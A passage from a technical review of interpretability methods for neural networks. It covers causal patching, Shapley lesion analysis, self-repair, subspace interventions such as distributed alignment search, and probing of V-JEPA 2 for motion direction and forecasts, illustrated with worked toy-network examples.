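Each correction takes another backward pass for each component, while patching that component exactly takes one forward pass, which uses less compute and has no error. For a short list of candidates, exact patching seems better.

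Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use exact patches on some components to correct the attribution patching estimates for the others. On a single text, the errors of many components have the same sign. They patch a representative sample, take the median error, and shift all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. They use the remaining exact patches to verify the largest estimates. With 256 exact patches per layer in Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17 to 26 percent lower than when the same computing time went to verification alone.

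The median has to come from a representative sample. When Zhang and colleagues took it from the largest estimates instead, the shift increased the error in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned on some texts and reused on others were also unreliable. They cut the error of average effects by 75 to 79 percent for factual recall, but raised it by 52 percent for one model on the task with names.

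With any of these methods, the screen can miss units that matter. To check for this, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the units that the screen ranked low. For each unit, they compare the results for subsets that contain it with the results for subsets that don't, which gives an upper bound on the effect it could have. They assume that the effects of separate units roughly add up.

### Units that cover for each other

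The effect of removing redundant units together is not the sum of their individual effects. In the earlier version of the toy network that forecasts p + max(v1, v2), removing either velocity unit leaves the forecast at 12, but removing both lowers it to 10. Even an exact search that removes one unit at a time would therefore miss both.

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly, avoids this mistake. One starts with all units removed, restores them one by one in some order, and records how much each raises the readout when it returns. A unit's Shapley value is its average contribution over all n! orders:

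φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [F(units before i, plus i) − F(units before i)]

Unit v1 raises the forecast by 2 in the half of the orders where it returns before v2 and adds nothing in the other half, so its average contribution is 1. The same is true of v2. Unit p gets 10 and c gets 0, so the four values add up to the full forecast of 12.

However, a Shapley value doesn't show how units combine. Both velocity units also get 1 if the network uses their average or the smaller of the two. To tell these cases apart, one can take the units' joint contribution and subtract what each contributes when the other is missing.

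| Forecast | v1 removed | Both removed | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p + average of v1 and v2 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 |
| p + smaller of v1 and v2 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 |
| p + larger of v1 and v2 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 2 − 2 − 2 = −2 |

A negative interaction means that the units are redundant, and a positive one that they need each other.

### Lesions in a network that plays Space Invaders

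Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared the two approaches in a network with only 19 neurons and 51 connections. The network plays the arcade game Space Invaders rather than predicting video, and they used its score as the readout. The network's 12 inputs describe two compressed frames, and its six outputs stand for actions. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

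They removed each neuron and each connection individually. They also tested combinations, but 19 neurons can be removed in about 10¹⁷ orders, which is too many to test exhaustively. They therefore sampled 1,000 orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections, which gave around 70,000 different combinations of lesions.

Removing neuron 0, the output for "no action", had almost no effect alone. But the most damaging single lesion was to one of its 11 connections, an inhibitory loop from the neuron to itself. One input excites the neuron, and the loop limits its activity. Without the loop, "no action" is selected over the other outputs too often and the player freezes. Removing the whole neuron also removes the exciting input, which prevents this problem. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, because a second lesion repairs the damage done by the first.

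Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of all the neurons, and its importance was attributed to the loop. The exciting connection had a large negative value, although removing it from the intact network made no difference. The negative value comes from combinations in which the loop was already missing.

A Shapley value describes a unit's average role across many damaged versions of a network, not its role in the intact one. In a video network, most of those versions would be in off-distribution states and might predict nothing recognizable. Removing small groups of units suspected of being redundant, such as those with the same tuning, seems more informative.

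### Self-repair

Later layers can also make up for a missing part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training and so favors models with backups.

A variant of the toy network shows how fixed weights can produce this. A later unit r computes ReLU(v2 − v1), and the forecast is p + v1 + r. Normally r is 0 and v1 supplies the whole movement. Removing v1 raises r to 2, and the forecast stays at 12. The forecast equals p + max(v1, v2), so the "repair" is just redundancy spread over two stages.

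One can detect this compensation by removing v1 while holding r at its original value of 0. The forecast then drops to 10, so the direct effect of v1 is 2. Its total effect is 0 because r makes up for that drop when it is free to change.

*Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of GPT-2 Small, traced part of the mechanism behind the earliest known case of compensation after ablation. When the model must choose between two names, three attention heads copy the right name to the output. If researchers ablate these heads, later heads change their contributions. The paper attributes 39 percent of the compensation to two heads that normally lower the copied name's score, and that lower it less when there is less copying to suppress.

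*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compared the direct and total effects of single attention heads on a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers had smaller total effects than direct effects, but this compensation was only partial. It also occurred for heads in the last layer, even though no attention or feed-forward layer comes after them. Later heads therefore can't fully explain the compensation, and the final rescaling of the activity probably contributes to it.

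All this evidence comes from language models, but PredNet's error corrections could similarly undo much of the damage from ablating a unit for only one frame.

### Searching for a set of units: GAN Dissection

An early attempt to find groups of units directly was GAN Dissection, by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*. They studied networks that generate still images of churches, kitchens and other scenes, and wanted to know which parts of the network produce the trees or the tables. They worked with channels, each consisting of all the units that apply the same filter at different positions. (Module E2 of PredNet has 192 channels of 1,280 units each, so working with channels shortens the search considerably.)

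They first screened by correlation. A separate program marked the trees in each generated image, and they measured how well the area where a channel was active overlapped with them. Then they tested sets of channels by forcing them off and on. The average causal effect of a set on trees is

effect = average tree area with the set forced on − average tree area with the set forced off

There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 channels out of 512, too many to test one by one. Bau and colleagues therefore gave each channel a number α that sets how far to force it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Since the effect changes smoothly with the α values, they could adjust all of them together by gradient descent. A penalty on the overall size of α kept the set small. They then ranked the channels by α.

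Removing more of the top-ranked channels from the church generator made more of the trees disappear, while the buildings remained. This effect was observed in the generated image itself, so it is good evidence that those channels produce trees.

A joint search can find redundant units that single tests miss. For the toy forecast p + max(v1, v2), forcing both velocity units halfway to 0 lowers the forecast from 12 to 11, and the search can use this change as a guide. For a video network, one could measure an object's predicted movement instead of the tree area and look for the smallest set of channels that changes that movement.

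### Confirming what a search finds

A search through thousands of units will turn up some that look important by luck. If 10,000 units have no real effect and their measured effects vary only by chance, the largest will typically be almost four standard errors above zero. Testing the selected units again on the same videos would reproduce the lucky result, so the final test needs new videos. These should preferably come from different recordings, because neighboring clips from the same recording are nearly the same.

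Fakhar and Hilgetag's network illustrates how large the effect of selection can be. They chose it as the best of 32 because it scored 1,300 points during its evolution, but it later averaged 337.

Testing more units also requires a stricter threshold for significance. At the usual level of 0.05, testing all 245,760 units in E2 would produce about 12,300 false positives. The Bonferroni correction, which Fakhar and Hilgetag used, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0000002 for E2. A shuffling test like the one Ye and colleagues used, with 5,000 shuffles, can't produce a p-value below about 0.0002, so it would need about five million shuffles per unit to reach this threshold. Screening units on one set of videos and confirming them on another allows a less strict threshold in the second stage. If 100 units pass the screen, that threshold is 0.0005, which 5,000 shuffles can reach.

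Researchers can't tell from new videos whether another network would work the same way. Training starts from random weights, so unit 57 in one PredNet doesn't correspond to unit 57 in another. Researchers have to repeat the whole procedure, including the screen, on each trained network and compare the results. Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned only one of their 32 networks, so it is unclear how often evolution produces the loop they found.

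For a claim about an architecture, the sample size is the number of trained networks, not the number of units or videos. If there were no real effect, five networks would all give results in the same direction 6 percent of the time by chance, and six would do so 3 percent of the time. A simple two-sided sign test therefore needs at least six networks to reach the 0.05 level.

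## Variables spread over many units

The searches described so far look for single units or sets of units. However, a network can encode a quantity such as motion direction in a weighted combination of units that also carry other information. The experimenter then has to intervene on the combination itself. A set of such combinations defines a *subspace* of the hidden state, which the experimenter can remove or exchange without disturbing the other information in those units.

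### One speed in two units

In the earlier variant of the toy network, the velocity units include a random number r, so that v1 = speed + r and v2 = speed − r. The clips are the same pair as before, 8 to 10 in the recipient and 12 to 10 in the donor. If r is 5 in the recipient and −1 in the donor, then (v1, v2) is (7, −3) in the recipient and (−3, −1) in the donor.

The forecast adds half the sum v1 + v2 to p, and r cancels in that sum. Written as a direction of length 1, the sum is d = (0.71, 0.71), and the amount of it in a state h is d·h. To *project out* the direction, one subtracts that amount:

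h′ = h − (d·h)d

To exchange it, one replaces the recipient's amount with the donor's:

h′ = h_recipient + (d·h_donor − d·h_recipient)d

For several directions, let V be a matrix whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The two operations become

h′ = h − VVᵀh

h′ = h_recipient + VVᵀ(h_donor − h_recipient)

If each column is a single unit, these are zero ablation and ordinary patching. (Experimenters often add the average amount back after projecting out, as in mean ablation.)

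| Change to the recipient | New (v1, v2) | Forecast, 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| none | (7, −3) | 12 |
| exchange v1 | (−3, −3) | 7 |
| exchange v2 | (7, −1) | 13 |
| exchange both units | (−3, −1) | 8 |
| exchange the sum | (3, −7) | 8 |
| exchange the difference, v1 − v2 | (1, 3) | 12 |
| project out the sum | (5, −5) | 10 |

Swapping v1 alone overshoots the donor's forecast of 8, and swapping v2 alone moves the forecast the wrong way, because each swap also transfers some of the difference in r. Swapping the sum gives exactly 8 and leaves r at 5. Swapping both units also gives 8 but overwrites r, which other parts of a real network might use.

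### Learning which directions to exchange

In a real network nobody knows d in advance. One can take it from the weights of a probe, or from the difference between the average states for two kinds of video. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a third way, distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions from the effect of exchanging them:

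1. Write down a simple causal model of the task, such as "forecast = position + speed".
2. For many pairs of inputs, compute what this model would output with the recipient's position and the donor's speed.
3. Exchange the subspace V in the network and compare its output with that answer.
4. Adjust V by gradient descent to reduce the difference, keeping the network's own weights fixed.

In the toy network, any direction other than the sum either lets some of r into the forecast or transfers none of the speed. The resulting errors differ from pair to pair, so training on many pairs leads to the sum direction. In Grant and colleagues' general form, DAS learns an invertible map from the hidden state to a set of subspaces, one for each variable in the causal model and one for everything else. The original method requires choosing the size of each subspace in advance. *Interpretability at Scale*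 (2023) replaces that choice with a mask that is also learned during training.

The first experiments with DAS, on networks that judge whether things are equal or whether one word entails another, found subspaces that matched the causal model perfectly. But the entailment subspace consisted of smaller parts that encoded the identity of the words. A perfect match therefore doesn't show that the variable is the smallest unit the network represents. A subspace for "moving right" could similarly consist of separate parts for different places in the image.

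### A subspace that works through a dormant pathway

An exchange can also succeed through a subspace the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. The network turns its input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. Unit h1 has no effect on the output. Unit h2 is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always 0 on real inputs. Only h3 passes x to the output.

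Exchanging the component along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) between a donor with x = 5 and a recipient with x = 1 changes both h1 and h2. The donor's h1 is 4 higher, and the exchange adds half of this difference to each of the recipient's two units. The recipient's state becomes (3, 2, 1) and its output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, which matches the donor's output although h3 is still 1. Combining unit c with a dormant unit in the original toy network would have the same effect.

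Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that mention two people, then repeat one of the names, and should continue with the other. They used DAS to learn one direction for the order of the names inside a feed-forward layer and another in the residual stream, the running sum that all layers add to. The feed-forward layer has 3,072 units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on later computation. They therefore split each direction into a part that affects later computation and a part that doesn't, and exchanged only the first part.

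| What they exchanged | Preference for the right name removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| direction learned there | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| part of it that later weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| direction learned there | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| part of it that later weights read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the feed-forward layer, removing the part of the direction that no later computation uses eliminates most of the effect, as expected if the direction works through a dormant pathway. In the residual stream, most of the effect remains after this removal, and Makelov and colleagues support that direction with further tests of the mechanism.

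### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include some of the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same split to h3, the unit that does carry the signal in the three-unit example. The part of h3's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Exchanging only this part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20 percent of the full effect, so h3's direction also fails the test.

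This calculation omits a step that an ordinary exchange of a direction requires, which is rescaling the part to length 1. With rescaling, the exchange has its full effect for both h3 and the dormant pathway, because the output weights read only one direction and both parts lie along it. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss. So the split doesn't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this example. That is a fair criticism of the example, but it applies less to GPT-2, where later weights read 768 dimensions and the split did separate the two learned directions.

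Wu and colleagues also object that only 4.2 percent of answers flip. Because GPT-2 solves the task 91.6 percent of the time, they regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to this signal, so an intervention on one of them that removes nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

The deeper disagreement is about what counts as part of the network. Wu and colleagues argue that real activity will usually vary partly in directions that later weights ignore, and that this is a normal property of distributed codes. Makelov and colleagues concede that, in their three-unit example, rotating the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one. In a transformer, though, such a rotation would have to mix units from separate components. Makelov and colleagues seem right to worry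 if the goal is to learn what the network does on ordinary videos, because the exchange gives h2 values that it never takes on real inputs.

### When a part does more than the whole

A simpler check is to exchange the whole state at the same place. In the toy table, exchanging v1 changed the forecast by −5, exchanging v2 changed it by +1, and exchanging both changed it by −4. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that effects add up this way in any network if the state is split into orthogonal parts and the changes are small enough for a linear approximation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite direction.

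Training that rewards the largest possible effect tends to find such parts. For the toy pair alone, the best single direction would lower the forecast by 5.6, to 6.4, well past the donor's 8. The dormant pathway is an extreme case, because exchanging a part of it has an effect even though exchanging the whole has none.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions in 14 language models. Just before the output, exchanging the whole state reproduces the donor's answer exactly. At that point, exchanging only the direction learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) with its usual objective had a larger effect than exchanging the whole state in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could. The typical effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times that of the whole exchange, depending on the model. The usual objective is cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the donor's answer even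 after the effect matches that of the whole exchange. When they instead trained with a squared error that targeted the effect of the whole exchange, the learned direction's effect was typically within 3 percent of that target.

This also changes how to read the GPT-2 table. Exchanging the learned direction in the feed-forward layer removed 46.7 percent of the preference, while exchanging the entire layer removed none. But exchanging the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, also had a larger effect than exchanging the whole residual stream (140.7 percent against 123.6 percent).

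The better objective is easy to use in video prediction because the donor's forecast of an object's position gives a specific target. A recovery score well above 1 for a learned subspace is a reason to be suspicious of the result.

### Where direction appears in V-JEPA 2

Joseph and colleagues looked for distributed variables in the frozen encoders of VideoMAE-v2 and three sizes of V-JEPA 2. They trained linear probes at each layer, mostly on activity averaged over all patches. One task was to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones in the matched pairs of IntPhys. For another task, they generated 392 videos of a single rolling ball, with eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions.

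In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy on the possible-or-impossible task rose from near 50 percent to between 85 and 95 percent about a third of the way through the encoder. It peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. A similar transition appeared in the largest VideoMAE-v2, but not reliably in the smaller versions. Probes for speed worked from the earliest layers, while probes for direction became reliable only at the transition, around layer 8 of 24 in the smallest V-JEPA 2. Probes for whether the frames were in the right order improved at a similar depth. Probes for counting objects and classifying images showed no such jump, so the transition isn't just a general effect of depth.

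Before the transition, signals about direction are tied to particular places in the image. After it, a probe can read the direction from individual patches, and a probe trained on one half of the image also works on the other half. A location-independent form of this information therefore appears at one third of the model's depth.

### The ring and the dimensions

To see how single units respond, Joseph and colleagues fitted each unit's activity with

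activity = β₀ + β₁·cos θ + β₂·sin θ

where θ is the direction of motion. The angle of (β₁, β₂) is the unit's preferred direction. At the transition, most units in the feed-forward layers had strong preferences, and together these covered the full circle. Joseph and colleagues call this a ring-shaped population code, like the one in area MT of the monkey brain. In layer 0 the preferences were disorganised, and speed never formed a ring.

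A ring needs many units but few dimensions. If every unit followed the formula exactly, the population's activity would trace an ellipse in a single plane as θ changed, so two dimensions would be enough to describe it. But changing activity only in that plane did not steer the decoded direction effectively, although Joseph and colleagues give no figures for this attempt.

The number of dimensions can be measured by training a probe for a variable, projecting its weights out of the activity, training another probe on what is left, and repeating until the probes fail. At the transition, this gave roughly 40 to 50 independent features for direction and about 20 for possible or impossible.

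These numbers are counts of the successive probes found, which isn't the same as the number of dimensions the variable occupies. Suppose v1 = speed + r and v2 = r. Changing the speed changes only v1, so speed occupies one direction. The best probe is v1 − v2, because it cancels r. Projecting out that probe's direction leaves both units at speed/2 + r, from which a second probe can still partly read the speed. The procedure therefore finds two features for a one-dimensional variable, although projecting out v1 would have removed the speed in one step.

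The same applies to motion direction. A linear probe for the sine and cosine of θ depends on how the activity covaries with those two numbers, and that covariance spans at most two directions. Projecting out just those two would leave nothing for such a probe to learn from the same videos. The count also depends heavily on the stopping rule and the data. In another analysis of the same encoder, the direction subspace had 136 dimensions at layer 8, 66 at layer 10 and 400 in each of the last four layers. The result is good evidence that information about direction is highly redundant, but weak evidence that the network needs dozens of dimensions to represent it. (Nor is that many always necessary for an edit: the one in a recurrent model that a later section follows through a rollout has rank 4.)

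Joseph and colleagues also compared the subspace for direction with the subspace for physical plausibility. Between 7 and 13 percent of the plausibility subspace lay within the direction subspace, about as much as expected for random subspaces of the same size. They conclude that the network does not reuse direction to compute physical plausibility. But a network could compute one quantity from another and store the result in different units. For example, a toy unit that signals "the ball has reversed" would depend entirely on v1 and v2 and still be at right angles to both.

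### Steering one direction or all of them

Steering at layer 8 with one probe's direction left the decoded angle more than 80 degrees from the target, while using all the probes' directions reduced the error to below 0.5 degrees. The later conference version describes the number of dimensions required as "orders of magnitude more" than in language models, where a single direction is often enough, but the difference between dozens of dimensions and one is closer to a single order of magnitude.

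Joseph and colleagues steered videos with eight evenly spaced directions towards a single target of 90 degrees. The average distance to the target was already 90 degrees before steering, so an error above 80 degrees means steering had almost no effect. The error below 0.5 degrees is less impressive than it looks, because the method calculates new activity for which all the steering probes give the target angle. If the same probes are then used to measure the result, success is nearly guaranteed, as it was in Alam's steering of VideoMAE.

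In a better test, Joseph and colleagues trained the steering probes on 240 videos and an evaluation probe on another 103, then steered the activity for those 103. Without steering, the evaluation probe's reading was on average 82.9 degrees from the target. The error stayed above 50 degrees with one to five steering probes and fell to 11.9 with 20. The steering therefore changes something that a separately trained probe also detects, and dozens of directions work better than a few.

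The evaluation probe reads layer 8, the same layer the experimenters edited, so the result can't show whether later layers use the subspace. It also doesn't explain why one probe fails. Training sets probe weights to cancel other variation, so they may not align with the change in activity when a ball changes direction. Swapping activity between two videos in which the ball moves in different directions would produce that natural change and might need fewer dimensions.

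### Suppressing local attention

Another experiment in the same study did let the network respond to the intervention. In the layers at the transition, some attention heads draw mostly on nearby patches and moments. Joseph and colleagues set the attention to nearby positions to zero in these layers and rescaled the remaining attention. They measured distance in space in patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and distance in time in steps of two frames.

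| Local attention suppressed | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

R² is the share of variance that the probe explains. Joseph and colleagues conclude that both motion tasks rely on a shared mechanism, but suppression affects the tasks very unevenly. Without attention to the nearest three time steps, the probe that classifies videos as possible or impossible performs close to chance, while the direction probe still explains 83 percent of the variance. The combined suppression in the last row almost eliminates the direction signal but leaves the possible-or-impossible task at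 61.7 percent.

The rows also show redundancy. Suppressing attention within 3 patches lowers R² for direction by 0.02, and suppressing attention within one time step lowers it by 0.03, but doing both lowers it by 0.83. Attention that is local in space and attention that is local in time appear to substitute for each other, like v1 and v2 in the toy network that uses the larger of the two. On the possible-or-impossible task, the separate losses of 11.1 and 1.9 points add up to 13.0, much closer to the joint loss of 16.6. Both tasks therefore need local attention, but probably different kinds.

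Image classification accuracy hardly changes in most rows, which is evidence against general damage, although stronger suppression lowers it to 11.2 percent. The study reports no matched control, such as equal suppression of distant attention or of local attention in other layers. The readouts are again probes rather than V-JEPA 2's own predictions.

### A 43-fold effect on an unnamed output

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, an ICML 2026 paper, makes the stronger claim that the smallest V-JEPA 2 encoder represents motion as a "causally functional latent variable". The study uses 400 synthetic clips with eight directions of motion. To find the motion subspace, it combines probes that favor few units, principal components within each class, and differences between class averages. It then applies three families of interventions with four matched controls.

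A probe identified the direction with 96 percent accuracy at layer 4 and 100 percent by layer 7, earlier than Joseph and colleagues' transition. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since choosing among eight directions is easier than estimating an angle, and Joseph and colleagues also found weaker signals before the transition. The subspace occupied 57 percent of the encoder's 1,024 dimensions, and ablating it at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of ablating random directions. The ratio was 54 in a larger V-JEPA 2 encoder but 5.3 on real video.

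The abstract doesn't name the output on which the study measured these effects, and of the four controls it mentions only random directions. If the output was a probe's, a large ratio is easy to obtain. The average states for eight directions of motion differ along at most seven dimensions. Projecting out those seven would remove all of the difference between the averages, whether or not the network used it. Projecting out seven random dimensions of the 1,024 would remove on average 0.7 percent of the difference's squared size, about 146 times less. A ratio of 43 measured on V-JEPA 2's own predictions would be far more informative.

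The paper also introduces two measures of portability, or how well a finding carries over. Subspace alignment (SAS) was 0.35, and retained causal effect (RCE) was 0.99. The paper interprets these values as evidence that the causal structure is much more stable than its geometry. This is possible because two subspaces can differ in most of their dimensions and still share the few that matter. But alignment between subspaces this large needs to be compared with chance. Under the overlap measure that Joseph and colleagues use, two random subspaces that each fill 57 percent of the dimensions would overlap by 57 percent, so 0.35 must either come from a different measure or lie below chance. A large subspace can also retain an effect simply because it includes so much of the hidden state. Testing random subspaces of equal size would show how much of the 0.99 is due to size alone.

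### Putting the predictor back

V-JEPA 2 has a predictor that could supply the missing readout. Joseph and colleagues came close to using one: they trained a new predictor on the activity of each encoder layer, and found that the middle layers gave the best results at telling plausible continuations from implausible ones. But they did not combine this with steering. An experiment that does could use the original predictor:

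1. Make pairs of clips in which the ball reaches the same position from different directions, and give the encoder only the frames up to that point.
2. Exchange the direction subspace at layer 8 and let the remaining layers run.
3. Have the predictor fill in the features of the next frames.
4. Read the ball's position from those features, using a probe trained on the features of real frames.
5. Repeat this with the whole layer, and with random subspaces that have the same number of dimensions and transfer an equally large change.

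The predictor comes between the edit and the last probe, so that probe would only translate the forecast into a position. Exchanging the whole layer should reproduce the donor's forecast, which gives a standard for measuring the subspace's effect. If exchanging the subspace moves the forecast most of the way to the donor's and exchanging random subspaces doesn't, V-JEPA 2 uses the subspace to predict. If only the probes at layer 8 respond, the subspace is like unit c in this respect.

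## Telling a code for the current state from a forecast

If exchanging a subspace changes V-JEPA 2's forecast, the subspace might encode either the ball's current direction of motion or the position it is about to reach. A network computes its forecasts from its representation of the present, so editing either one changes the prediction. Distinguishing them requires more than one readout, and scenes in which the ball's current motion and future position vary independently.

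### Why decoding the future proves little

When the ball moves from 8 to 10, no unit in the toy network holds the next position, 12. Yet a probe that computes p + v1 gets the next position right on every video, and p + 3·v1 gives the position three steps ahead. The hidden state supplies only the current position and speed, and the probe computes the forecast from them.

A probe can score well at predicting future position by using only the current position, p. Suppose p is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, and at every position half the balls move right by 2 per step and half move left by 2. A probe that uses only p then explains 71 percent of the variance in the next position and 22 percent of the variance in position three steps ahead.

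A state is *predictively sufficient* if someone who knows it would gain nothing from the earlier frames:

P(future | state, earlier frames) = P(future | state)

For a ball moving at constant speed, position and velocity together are sufficient to predict its future path. A flexible enough probe can decode as much about the future from such a state as from the whole video, so a good description of the present should allow accurate decoding of the future.

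Decoding a future state from the hidden units is more informative when the probe couldn't have calculated that state itself. A fair baseline is the same kind of probe trained on the true current positions and velocities. If the probe on the hidden units does no better than this baseline, there is no evidence of a forecast. If it does better, the network has probably done some of the predicting already, though it may not use the result.

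### Four roles and their horizon profiles

A unit that the network uses can play one of four roles:

- *Shared state* affects the present readout and the forecasts alike.
- *Present-only detail* affects the present readout but no forecast.
- A *current dynamical variable* describes how the scene is changing now. It affects forecasts but not the present readout.
- An *explicit forecast* holds the result of a prediction, such as the ball's next position.

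The toy network needs two more units to illustrate all four. Unit q holds the camera's shake in the current frame, which displaces the ball's image but does not affect later frames. The present readout therefore becomes p + q. Unit f holds the next position, p + (v1 + v2)/2, and the one-step forecast now copies f. Longer forecasts still use p, v1 and v2 directly.

The test is to intervene once and read both the present and several horizons. The resulting list of effects is the unit's *horizon profile*.

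| Unit raised by 1 | Present | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | shared state |
| q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | present-only detail |
| v1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | current dynamical variable |
| f | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | explicit forecast |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

For v1, the shift in the k-step forecast is k/2.

A zero in the present column is informative only if the present readout can detect changes of that size, which an edit to p would confirm. The world model of Hafner and colleagues has readouts for both the present and the future, but PredNet outputs only the next frame, so an experimenter would have to add a probe for the present.

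An effect that grows with the horizon isn't enough to show that a unit encodes velocity. In a rollout, adding 1 to f changes the forecasts from 12, 14 and 16 to 13, 16 and 19, because the network then computes a speed of 3 from the positions 10 and 13. Adding 1 to both v1 and v2 produces the same forecasts.

### Why a one-sided result is enough

Neuropsychologists value double dissociations, in which one injury impairs task A but not task B, and another impairs B but not A. The equivalent here would be some units that affect only the readout of the present and others that affect only the forecast. This shouldn't be required, because forecasts depend on the current state. Predicting where the ball will be requires knowing where it is, so editing p has to change both readouts. Only editing details like q could change the readout of the present alone, and training on next-frame error gives a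 network little reason to keep such details.

One can reasonably expect an edit to change the forecasts without changing the present readout, but not the reverse. Testing for this effect requires a matched control, because even random additions to the toy network disturbed the three-step forecast more than the present readout. Damage that grows with the forecast horizon could therefore come from almost any edit.

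### The wall test

Velocity is hard to tell from a forecast because it affects only future frames. It still describes the present, because the ball has a velocity of 2 now, whatever happens to it next.

Adding a wall can distinguish a unit that codes the forecast position from one that codes the current velocity. Suppose a ball at 10 moves at 2 per step toward a wall at 11, and the network has learned that balls bounce. The ball travels 1 to the wall and 1 back, so the correct forecast is 10, instead of 12 without the wall. When the wall appears, the forecast unit changes from 12 to 10, while the velocity unit stays at 2.

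| | No wall | Wall at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| value of v1 | 2 | 2 |
| value of f | 12 | 10 |
| forecast, 1 step | 12 | 10 |
| forecast after adding 1 to v1 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| forecast after adding 1 to f | 13 | 11 |

The last two rows add a causal version of the test. Adding 1 to v1 raises the average speed to 2.5, so without a wall the ball ends up further to the right. With the wall, it bounces sooner and ends up further to the left, so the same edit shifts the forecast in the opposite direction. Adding 1 to f raises the forecast by 1 in both scenes, because f already includes the wall's effect.

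A unit that changes when the wall appears may encode the wall rather than the forecast. Moving the wall to 20 is a good control, since the ball can't reach it in one step. A unit that encodes the wall's position still responds, but f stays at 12. One can also compare the bouncing ball with a ball at rest at 10. Their velocities differ, but both will be at 10 in the next frame, so f should be the same.

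Some units will still be hard to classify. For example, a signal that the ball is about to hit the wall describes the current relation between the two, but it also implies what comes next. The wall test shows whether a unit comes before or after the point where the network applies the rules of motion, but a deep network may apply them gradually over many layers.

Joseph and colleagues' synthetic videos of rolling balls would suit this test. One could render each video twice, with and without a wall just ahead of the ball, and check whether the direction subspace at layer 8 changes before the bounce.

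### Equal presents and equal futures

Both balls end at 10 in the earlier minimal pair, so a unit that differs between the clips can't be coding only the state they share. But v1, v2 and f all differ between the clips, so we can't use this pair to tell whether the unit codes velocity or an explicit forecast.

Two clips can have different current states but the same next position. A ball at 10 moving right at speed 2 and a ball at 14 moving left at speed 2 will both be at 12 in the next frame. Since f is 12 in both clips, patching it between them changes nothing, while patching both velocity units from the second clip into the first lowers the first clip's one-step forecast from 12 to 8. After two steps the balls will be at 14 and 10, so a unit that holds a two-step forecast should still differ between the clips.

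### Objects behind a screen

When an object is out of sight, the network has to infer its current position. If a ball disappears behind a screen at position 10 and keeps moving by 2 per step, it is at 16 three steps later. A unit that holds 16 at that moment encodes the current position, even though the network could only compute it by running its earlier state forward. If the unit holds 18 instead, it encodes a forecast of the position one step ahead.

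Nayebi, Rajalingham and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Foundations of Mental Simulation*, compared models with recordings from monkeys playing Mental-Pong, a game in which a ball disappears behind a screen for about 0.9 seconds before the monkey intercepts it with a paddle. The recordings covered 1,889 units in dorsomedial frontal cortex. None of the models had trained on the game. Each received the frames in which the ball was visible, then kept running without new frames. Nayebi and colleagues fitted linear maps from each model's hidden state to each recorded unit and to the hidden ball's position and velocity.

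| What they used to predict the recordings | Match (correlation, in percent) |
|---|---|
| models that predict pixels | 14 to 25 |
| two video-trained encoders (VC-1 and R3M), last visible frame only | 19 and 25 |
| the same encoders with a module that predicts their features | 46 to 49 |
| true position of the hidden ball | 51 |
| true position and velocity | 61 |

Models matched the recordings better when the ball's position and velocity could be read more accurately from their hidden states (r = 0.70). FitVid, one of the pixel models, predicted a ball that stayed still.

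This is good correlational evidence that some predictive models keep track of a hidden object. Nayebi and colleagues didn't intervene on the models' units, so it doesn't show which units the models use for this. It also doesn't show whether the matched neurons encode the ball's current position or its future one, because a linear map with access to position and velocity can form p + k·v for any k and so fit either equally well. Only data from around a bounce could distinguish the two.

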